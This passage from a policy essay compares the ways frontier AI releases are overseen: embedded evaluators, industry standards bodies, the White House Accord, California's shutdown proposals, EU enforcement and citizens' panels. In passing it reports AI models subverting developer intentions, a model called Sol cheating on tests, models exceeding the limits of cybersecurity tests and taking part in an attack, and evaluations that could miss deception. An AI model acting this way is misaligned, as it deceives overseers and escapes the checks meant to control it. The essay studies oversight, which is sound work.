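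METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, but it has no veto, as it confirmed in a statement quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the hidden text. In March, METR (2026) had already commented on all five redactions in its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. It thought one label was inaccurate and suggested a better one, but agreed that disclosing any of the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk.

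These terms apply only to the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions.

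When OpenAI announced its programme on November 16, it gave each of the four organisations a separate task, some of them narrow. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR can choose its own priorities, but only within one large training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

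Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms of the four. Its team must judge whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert the company's intentions, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's team is the same size as METR's at Anthropic, so the two arrangements are easy to compare.

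| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about models subverting their developer |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees, and Apollo must involve the company before substantive talks with others |
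| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Information whose disclosure is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |

OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But if an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company ran an important test on the wrong version of a model, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

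The critics mainly complain that this is not the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the radio station that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Employees can point out questions that an outsider would not think to ask. None of the organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages, which would show them what staff are worried about. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

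OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims.

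The critics are right about the promise, because a reviewer who needs permission to talk to most staff and cannot read their messages is not being treated like an employee. The lack of an industry standard also explains less than OpenAI suggests, because Anthropic had published more generous terms a month earlier. Still, developers have some reason for caution. Both companies feared that outside reviewers could leak trade secrets. Outside testing can also create its own risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside partners.

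Even with full access, an evaluator would have more material than she could read. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar point about Anthropic, arguing that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time just keeping up.

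Embedded evaluators may also have no current assessment of a model when a company wants to launch it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whole companies, and METR designed the exercise to run periodically, regardless of release plans. This suits dangers that arise inside the company, but a body deciding whether to release a new model might have only a report from months earlier.

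Neither programme's published terms let the evaluators stop a release. Before Apollo Research joined OpenAI's programme, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. Transluce hopes to begin a second assessment in early 2027, for which OpenAI intends to disclose how its test results inform release decisions. That would at least let an outsider see whether OpenAI's decision-makers respond to bad results.

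### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The case for deferring to evaluators assumes they have nothing to gain from a favourable result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for the first phase of its evaluation work, and Clubic reports that each company plans to invest at least a billion dollars in this area over five years. Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

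Goodfire has a different tie to a developer. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Turning down such an offer shows some independence, but an evaluator that hopes for one has a reason to please the developer.

METR says it takes no funding from the large laboratories, though they give it free access to their models. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it probably depends less on a client's goodwill than a small testing firm does. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because METR and Anthropic both have ties to the AI safety movement. Shared beliefs, which are harder to rule out than financial ties, could make METR too trusting of a company whose staff think as it does, but could also make it stricter about the dangers the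 movement fears most.

Developers can withhold access as well as money, so even an evaluator that accepts no fees cannot do its work if the developer stops inviting it. At a California Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous said that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories would keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quoted him when it reported a state panel's advice to license auditors and consider having officials assign them to developers.

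Saurous's admission is more credible because he was describing his own organisation's position, but he gave no example of the pressure changing a result. METR's publications suggest that it can resist some of this pressure. It told readers that OpenAI could have blocked its conclusions about Sol, and it reported the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. But readers can judge only what METR chose to publish. Soft pressure might lead an evaluator to leave out an awkward test or accept a shorter visit without anyone outside noticing.

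A developer that wanted others to defer to its evaluators could reduce this pressure by signing contracts with them that covered its next several models, so that it could not drop an evaluator after one unfavorable report. The contracts could also set the evaluator's access and minimum testing time, so that the evaluator would not have to renegotiate them before every launch.

### When two evaluators disagree

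It is hard to find clear public cases of two competent outside evaluators reaching opposite verdicts on the same release, partly because developers control much of what evaluators can publish. GPT-5.5 comes close, because OpenAI's external testers reportedly found that the final safeguards worked, while AISI could not confirm it. The disagreement was about whether the evidence was sufficient, since AISI had no contrary result for the final version.

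When two evaluators give different answers, a decision-maker should first check whether they tested the same thing. One may have had an early version and the other the final one, or one may have spent a day on an attack that took the other a month. They may also have scored the same behaviour differently. If one evaluator had counted Sol's cheating as failure and another as success, they would have reported time horizons of about 11 hours and more than 270 hours without disagreeing about what the model did. They could quickly find such a difference by exchanging raw results.

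When two evaluators run comparable tests and disagree, a positive finding usually deserves more weight than a clean one. Suppose each evaluator detects a serious flaw 70% of the time when there is one and wrongly reports one 5% of the time when there is none, and that a flaw is as likely as not before the tests. One evaluator then reports a flaw and the other finds nothing. The positive finding multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.70/0.05, which is 14, and the clean result multiplies them by 0.30/0.95, which is about 0.32. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the odds are now about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 82%, rather than the 50% that would remain if the two results cancelled out. It is better still for the second evaluator to try to repeat the first one's attack, which may settle the disagreement in an afternoon.

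Evaluators cannot settle a disagreement about a forecast in this way. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a serious failure within a year at 1% and another puts it at 4%. If the parties have agreed to accept anything below 5%, they can release the model without deciding who is right. If their limit is 2%, they need to know why the estimates differ. They could ask each evaluator which test result would change her estimate and run that test, or they could begin with a limited release that the developer can withdraw. Open weights cannot be withdrawn once released, so in that case an unresolved disagreement is a reason to wait.

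Always following the most cautious evaluator gives each one a veto, and every added veto holds back more safe models. Letting the developer rely on any single favourable verdict is worse. If each evaluator independently passes 20% of unsafe models by mistake, a developer that asks four of them has a 59% chance of getting at least one approval for an unsafe model. To prevent this, the developer should have to name its evaluators before testing starts and let all of them publish their results.

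OpenAI could have postponed the launch of GPT-5.5 until AISI had tested the final safeguards. If AISI had broken them, OpenAI could have tried the same attack itself. If AISI had failed, there would have been a second clean result from testers whose work OpenAI did not run.

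## The view that a regulator or standards authority should decide

The UK's AI Security Institute had no legal power to make OpenAI postpone the launch of GPT-5.5. Supporters of regulation want to give some body that power. That body could be a regulator, which is a public agency that enforces the law, or a standards authority, which may be private and which writes rules and checks whether companies follow them.

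### The case for one authority

A single authority can hold every competitor to the same standard. Suppose five developers have built similar dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own model safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases its model. An authority that was no more accurate, but decided for all five, would have only a 10% chance of making that mistake. A developer that spends six weeks repairing a safeguard also loses less ground if its rivals have to meet the same standard.

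A regulator with the right powers can also demand information that the developer would rather keep private, and fine the developer for refusing. Even embedded evaluators need the developer's consent to see such information.

The power to stop a release matters most when the developer is confident and wrong. In May 2026 the White House was considering a plan to have officials examine new models before release, possibly without the power to block them. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also thought the public should not have to depend on the discretion of a few executives, even when they use it well. She accepted that Anthropic may have done so when it withheld its Mythos model that spring.

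The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test for when people should obey an authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is legitimate for a person if they would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement.

On Raz's test, a developer that knows its model better than the regulator does may still do better to obey, because commercial pressure may distort how it uses that knowledge. Only their disagreements count, since obeying changes nothing when they agree. If a regulator and a developer disagree about 20 models of similar importance and the regulator is right about 14 of them, the developer would have done better to obey. An authority can also pass the test on one subject and fail it on another. A body of security specialists might judge cyberattacks better than any developer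 does but have nothing useful to add about chatbots for lonely teenagers.

### FINRA and the Hassabis proposal

Most American plans for such an authority start from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokerage firms. The law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and expulsion usually ends the firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

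FINRA's by-laws require the public members of its board to outnumber the industry members. In recent years the board has had 22 seats, with 11 for public members, ten for the industry and one for FINRA's chief executive. The member firms elect seven of the ten industry members. Small firms choose three, medium-sized firms one and large firms three, so the large firms cannot fill all the industry's seats.

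If everyone attends, a motion needs 12 votes to pass. If members also vote with their group, the 11 public members can block a motion but cannot pass one, and the industry members need the chief executive and at least one public member to pass one. Public members are those with no significant business ties to a brokerage firm. The board appoints them, and ordinary investors do not elect them.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and for deceptive behaviour, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. AI companies would fund it and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

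Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could submit its model a week before launch and leave the testers little time to find problems. A company that disliked the verdict could still launch during this phase, though Hassabis expected the prestige of being tested to encourage participation. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

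The board would give experts the seats that FINRA's board reserves for the public. Independent experts are suited to questions of fact, and some of them could well be evaluators. But the proposal, as TechCentral describes it, sets aside no seats for affected users and does not specify who would appoint the experts or how many votes a model would need to pass.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's proposal within a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with the direction but wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The difference matters most when a developer refuses to comply, because a federal agency would have the power to block the launch from the start, whereas the body Hassabis proposed would first have to prove itself and then wait for the government to make its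 tests compulsory.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned that design choices would determine whether such a body worked. One of the most important was whether the government would supervise it. The original plan included federal oversight, but a draft executive order soon failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan, and the companies went ahead without it.

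OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

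The authority does not appear to have formally launched. A news aggregator reported in early October that it had, without confirmation from the companies. Stan describes plans for it to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors. The companies have not published how many seats the board will have, whether evaluators or affected users will get any, how the board will vote, or what the authority could do to a member that ignored it.

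That last gap matters more than it would at FINRA. A brokerage firm that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, but an AI developer that left a purely voluntary authority could keep selling its models. Members could sign contracts penalizing rule violations, but those contracts would not bind a developer that never joined. Meta, which rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, could stay out.

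### The White House Accord

Five days after The Information's report, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document creates no common authority. According to National Law Review, each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor to check it again. An independent committee of the company's board then receives the reports and makes sure staff fix the problems.

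The developer therefore still decides whether to release a model. The accord does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious fault, and it does not give the auditor a vote. It sets no qualifications for auditors, does not require companies to publish their reports, and names no federal agency to supervise them. Affected users have no role in it.

On December 3 the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. According to a White House statement quoted by CNA, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will monitor whether its models gain access to systems in unexpected ways by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before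 the company has set minimum standards for the controls being audited.

The accord may be enforceable even though it has no penalties. The Cato Institute points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers, might punish a company for breaking a public promise. Cato also welcomes letting companies pick their own auditors, because government licensing can be slow and rigid. But the FTC would enforce only what the company had promised. A company might keep every promise in the accord by carrying out its audits, even if its board then approved a dangerous model.

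### Shutdown orders in California

California's government proposed a much stronger arrangement in November. The Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The experts were three professors and Jason Goldman, a technology executive and former White House chief digital officer.

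Under the plan, the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. California has already passed part of the necessary law. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a bill on independent verification organisations became law on September 9, and the state must start certifying them by January 2028.

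The November recommendations go further by having the state license these auditors and revoke the licence of any that lose their independence or technical expertise. The auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting companies hire them. Assigned auditors would still report to officials, who would have the power to act, and would not decide on releases themselves.

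UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal that would let officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The developer would have to obey at once, but could challenge the order and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. The emergency services office would then investigate the incident. The Fable 5 order, by contrast, contained no specifics.

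According to Jefferson Public Radio, the proposed shutdown power would apply only when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system itself, so it would not be a routine approval step before every launch. The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk and leave out harms such as discrimination and job losses, which many affected users may care about more. Neither the governor's statement nor the press accounts describe a board on which evaluators or users would vote.

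California cannot yet issue such orders. The legislature would have to pass the recommendations into law, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on shutdown powers. Other states have chosen slower forms of control. Tam notes, for instance, that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

### What the EU can do now

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Developers do not need the office's permission to release a model. Those that signed the EU's Code of Practice judge for themselves whether a model's risk is acceptable, but the Commission can challenge that judgement afterwards.

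The AI Office can begin by asking a developer for documents. If these do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the office suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer then has to provide access, which can include the source code. If the evaluation confirms a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

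A developer that refuses to hand over information, give access or carry out a required measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

Evaluators and affected users can advise the Commission but have no vote on its decisions. Industry, academics and civil society sit on an advisory forum. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which can lead to an investigation, but the Commission decides what to do about the result.

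The table compares these designs with FINRA. In none of the AI designs do affected users have a known vote.

| Design | Who has seats | Who decides, and by what rule | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (brokers) | 11 public members, ten from industry and the chief executive | The board, by majority, under SEC supervision | Fine, suspension or expulsion |
| Hassabis's proposal | A majority of independent experts, plus industry, government and open-source members | The new body, by a rule not yet specified | At first nothing, later exclusion from the US market |
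| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| White House Accord | No common body, only a committee of each company's board | The company | No penalty in the accord, but possible FTC action |
| California's recommendations | No board described | State officials, subject to the courts | Immediate shutdown order in an emergency |
| EU AI Act | Commission officials, with experts and stakeholders as advisers | The Commission, subject to the courts | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

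### Capture by the largest companies

A regulator can end up serving the companies it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, saw the dispute as one over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

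Even a sensible rule can favor large companies over small ones. A developer with billions in revenue could easily afford a test that costs $10 million per model, but the same test could bankrupt a start-up. Smaller companies also had little part in the early negotiations. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that smaller developers were unhappy that the government had kept its framework private after meeting the major companies. The Cato Institute similarly objects that smaller companies had no say in shaping the accord.

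Hassabis's proposal answers part of this objection, since it exempts start-ups and academic systems and gives independent experts a majority. It is weaker on funding. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need excellent staff and a great deal of computing power. If companies could cut their contributions after a decision they disliked, the experts' majority would do much less to protect the body's independence. A levy fixed by law would prevent such cuts.

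The authority may find it harder to recruit independent experts than to secure funding. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into the private sector. Many people qualified to sit on the authority's board will therefore have worked for a developer or hope to. The authority could bar board members from working for developers for two years after they leave, but some of the best candidates would then refuse to serve.

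Financial regulation gives another reason to keep a public agency in charge. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The SEC supervises FINRA, and such supervision makes a self-regulator easier to correct if the industry captures it. The companies planning the Standards Authority have borrowed FINRA's model without that supervision.

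### Whether officials can judge the models

An authority would do badly on Raz's test if it did not understand the AI systems it was judging. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of frontier models or evaluating developers' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Private owners also hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, by Hatheway's figures.

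Testing is expensive even for specialists. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model METR used to examine the evidence came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A regulator without its own computing budget could also end up relying on a developer for free access and using a model related to the one it is investigating.

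Supporters can answer that governments have already built some of this expertise. The UK institute has tested frontier models for three years, and its American counterpart found the serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. A regulator can also oversee frontier models without knowing how to build one. It can require the developer to demonstrate that a safeguard works, have a licensed auditor repeat the demonstration, and charge the developer for the computing. National Law Review adds that such rules may last longer than detailed technical instructions, which could soon be out of date.

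But engineers may speak less freely to a testing body that has the power to block their releases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stresses that the institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers and wants to work with them on good practice. One solution is to let the testing institute keep this cooperative role and give the power to block releases to a separate agency. That agency would need its own right to see the evidence, or developers could avoid a block by telling the institute less.

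### Political pressure

An official who can stop a release can use that power to reward friends or punish critics. The Cato Institute warns that the White House Accord leaves the government's role so vague that the president could impose sanctions on AI companies with little justification. Cato mentions export controls as a possible way to keep a model off the market. TechCentral reports that critics of Hassabis's plan feared something similar, that Washington would keep its power to stop releases and merely gain an easier way to use it.

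Politics can also make a regulator too lenient. Trump has called warnings about the dangers of AI "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times. If he could appoint and fire the head of an AI agency at will, he could choose someone who would approve every American model to keep the country ahead of China.

Legislators can limit both kinds of pressure. They could give the authority's members fixed terms and require the authority to publish its tests in advance and its reasons afterwards. They could also let developers appeal to a court, as California's plan does. Anthropic's draft bill would have made the Fable 5 order harder to issue by requiring the government to go through a federal judge, although a judge who has never seen a jailbreak might rely heavily on the government's experts.

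A private authority would be further from the president's control, but the US Constitution limits how far Congress can hand government power to private organisations. Frazier considers whether a FINRA for AI would exceed that limit. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the brokerage firm Alpine Securities, that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a private authority might need a federal agency to confirm any ban on a release. That would expose the decision to political pressure again, though the agency would have to overrule a published expert judgement to change it.

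### Developers of open-weight models

The three companies planning the Standards Authority keep the weights of their best models private. If they write the tests, they may come to define a safe release as one with their own safeguards, such as monitoring customers and closing accounts, and no open-weight model could meet that definition.

Hassabis's proposal would put representatives of open-source developers on the board and apply the same rules to open and closed models. A seat would let them object to a test that rates a model as dangerous only because it is open. It would not guarantee them the same results as closed developers, and probably should not, because an open release cannot be reversed and so calls for stronger evidence of safety. The authority could give developers a fair way to provide that evidence, for instance by having testers remove a model's safeguards and measure what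 it can then do.

Chinese models, which include some of the most capable open-weight ones, would be harder for an American body to control. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how such a body would make Chinese developers like DeepSeek and Zhipu AI submit their models. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, argues instead that broad access to AI makes people safer. An American authority could ban US companies from selling a Chinese model, but anyone could still download the weights from a server abroad. A strict rule might restrain American developers of open models without keeping similar models away from attackers.

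Supporters reply that this is a reason to coordinate internationally. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to present ideas at the G20 meeting in December for a regulatory coalition of willing countries, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). A coalition without China would still leave the gap open, but it could stop developers from moving between member countries to find the easiest test, and its rules would cover most of the large developers whose products its members use.

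### When the authority is wrong

When one authority decides for everyone, its mistakes also affect everyone. In the earlier example of five developers, if all the models are safe and each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly holding its model back, the chance that all five hold back is 1 in 100,000. Users will almost certainly get at least one model. An authority with the same error rate, making one decision for all five, would withhold them all 10% of the time.

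| Mistake | Five separate decisions | One authority |
|---|---|---|
| At least one dangerous model comes out | 41% | 10% |
| No safe model comes out | 0.001% | 10% |

The difference would be smaller in practice, because developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Central control still involves a trade-off, and it makes the most sense when a single bad release could do enormous damage and users could manage without the new model for a while. If the new model were only a slightly better writing assistant, users would lose more from central control than they gained.

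Wrongful approvals can spread across developers too. If an authority's test misses a form of deception, every developer may train its models until they pass that test and stop looking for the problem. Developers who set their own tests would miss different things. The authority could reduce this danger by keeping some of its tests secret, changing them often and paying outsiders to find models that pass but should not. It could also set only a minimum standard and leave each developer free to hold back a model that meets it.

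Having separate authorities in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels gives some protection against wrongful approval, since one can act on a danger another has missed. It also makes it more likely that a safe model will be wrongly blocked. An authority can limit the harm from wrongful holds by letting holds expire after, say, 60 days unless it produces new evidence. It can't limit the harm from wrongly approving open weights in the same way, because people can keep using the copies they have downloaded.

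## The view that affected users should share the decision

None of the published plans for AI authorities appears to give affected users a vote, although officials who block a model would do so on users' behalf. Some people think users should share the decision themselves. They accept that engineers know more about how a model might fail, but deny that this makes engineers or officials better judges of how much risk other people should live with.

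### The claim of people who bear the risk

A surgeon may know that an operation has a 2% chance of causing paralysis, but the patient decides whether the benefit is worth the risk. Although the surgeon's training is a good reason to believe her estimate, it gives her no authority over how much the patient should mind being paralysed. Similarly, an evaluator may be the best person to estimate the chance that a model's safeguards will fail, but no better placed than a layperson to say whether a more capable coding assistant is worth that risk.

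People exposed to an AI model often can't refuse the risk as a patient can refuse an operation. An attacker who uses a new model to steal hospital records harms patients who may never have heard of the model. They can't opt out individually, so they can consent only by taking part in a decision with everyone else who is exposed. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the underlying principle as the right of people affected by a policy to comment on it and understand the reasons for it. This right is less than a vote, and supporters of a shared decision go further because a company can listen to comments and then do what it had already planned.

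On this view, each affected person should have a say in the decision but not a veto. Nobody could release a model if everyone exposed to it had to agree. The people who would benefit from the model also have a claim to be considered.

Elected governments are a limited substitute for giving users a share in the decision, because elections come years apart and cover hundreds of issues, and a user in Kenya has no vote for the government that oversees OpenAI. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) argues that AI policy is too complex, ambiguous and contested for a purely technical approach, and that structured public argument suits it better. Its framework is for policymakers, who would still make the final decision.

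There is also the practical argument that users know things developers and evaluators don't. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) separates this motive from the belief that including affected people is right in itself. The difference matters because a company that consults users only to improve its product can stop once it finds a cheaper source of the same information, whereas people with a right to be consulted keep it even if their answers teach the company nothing.

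### Six levels of public control

Having a say can mean anything from answering a survey to making the decision. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) defines six levels by how much of a decision a democratic process controls and how much stays with a single authority, such as a company. The paper's main example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI. The table applies its definitions to a release that a public panel wants to hold back.

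| Level | Who has the power | What happens to the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer decides alone | There is no panel, and the developer launches |
| 1 | The public advises when the developer asks | The developer may launch anyway |
| 2 | The public's decision stands by default, but the developer can amend or veto it by a process or criteria fixed beforehand | The model stays back unless the developer can use its veto |
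| 3 | The public's decision is binding if it is feasible and within the panel's remit | The model stays back |
| 4 | The developer has also committed in advance to when a binding process must start | The model stays back, and the developer could not have avoided asking |
| 5 | The public also controls when and how such processes take place, under a system of checks and balances | The model stays back, under rules the developer did not write |

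Ovadya and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a company might put release decisions at Level 2 and the rules for a model's behaviour at Level 4. At Level 2, the panel's power depends largely on the grounds on which the developer can veto its decision. If the developer can overrule the panel whenever it considers this necessary, the panel's verdict is effectively advisory. The developer gives up much more control if it can overrule the panel only when an outside evaluator certifies that the panel relied on a factual mistake.

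Level 3 has a different weakness, which is that the developer still chooses when to consult a panel. It could consult a binding panel about an uncontroversial image generator and release its most dangerous model without one. For release decisions, moving from Level 3 to Level 4 may therefore matter more than moving from Level 2 to Level 3.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that handing power to a poor process can provoke a backlash, so a higher level is not always better. They do not say which level any particular decision deserves. Before a company moves to a higher level, they want the process to be representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. They also want the company to be able to bind itself, and outsiders to trust and oversee the process.

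### How a citizens' panel would reach a verdict

The organisers first choose people by lot, a method called sortition, and usually adjust the sample so that its mix of ages, regions and education resembles the population's. This avoids most disputes over who represents users. For its Community Forums, Meta recruits through polling firms and helps participants with technology, internet access and childcare, since otherwise people with more free time and better equipment would be overrepresented.

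A panel can be fairly small. If 60% of the public would oppose a release, a majority of a random panel of 100 would oppose it about 97% of the time, assuming nobody changes their mind. If only 51% would oppose it, the figure drops to about 54%, so a narrow vote is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

Next, the participants study a briefing. A briefing on a release would have to cover what the model can do, what the evaluators found, which findings the developer disputes, and what people would lose if the model weren't released. The developer and its critics could write it together, with separate passages where they disagree.

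The participants then discuss the briefing in small groups. Meta's forums use groups of eight to ten on a Stanford platform, where an AI moderator guides the discussion and people take turns speaking. Between discussions, the participants question a panel of experts, who also correct mistakes made in the groups.

Finally, the panel gives its answer. Meta's forums use Deliberative Polling, in which participants complete a survey before and after the discussion and do not have to agree. A citizens' assembly usually writes recommendations instead. A release panel could vote on whether to release the model, or vote on the highest chance of serious failure it would accept and let the evaluators determine whether the model exceeds it.

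The evidence that discussion improves people's judgement comes mostly from ordinary politics. According to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, participants in political discussion forums learn a lot about the issues, often move towards more moderate positions, and become more willing to accept results they dislike. This willingness could be valuable after a disputed release, but the finding concerns people who took part, and hundreds of millions of users would at most read about the panel.

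### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. The participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers selected rules based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand into a constitution, and trained a model on it. The constitution is a list of principles that the model uses during training to evaluate its own answers.

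Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a model trained on principles drawn from the public's statements showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public therefore seems able to write usable rules, though four of the researchers turned its raw statements into the final text. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Ovadya and colleagues rated the project as a move from Level 0 to Level 1.

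OpenAI began by funding research into ways of consulting the public about AI behaviour. Its 2023 Democratic Inputs programme gave ten teams $100,000 each for this work, but OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding.

Two years later, OpenAI ran its own consultation. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. After internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

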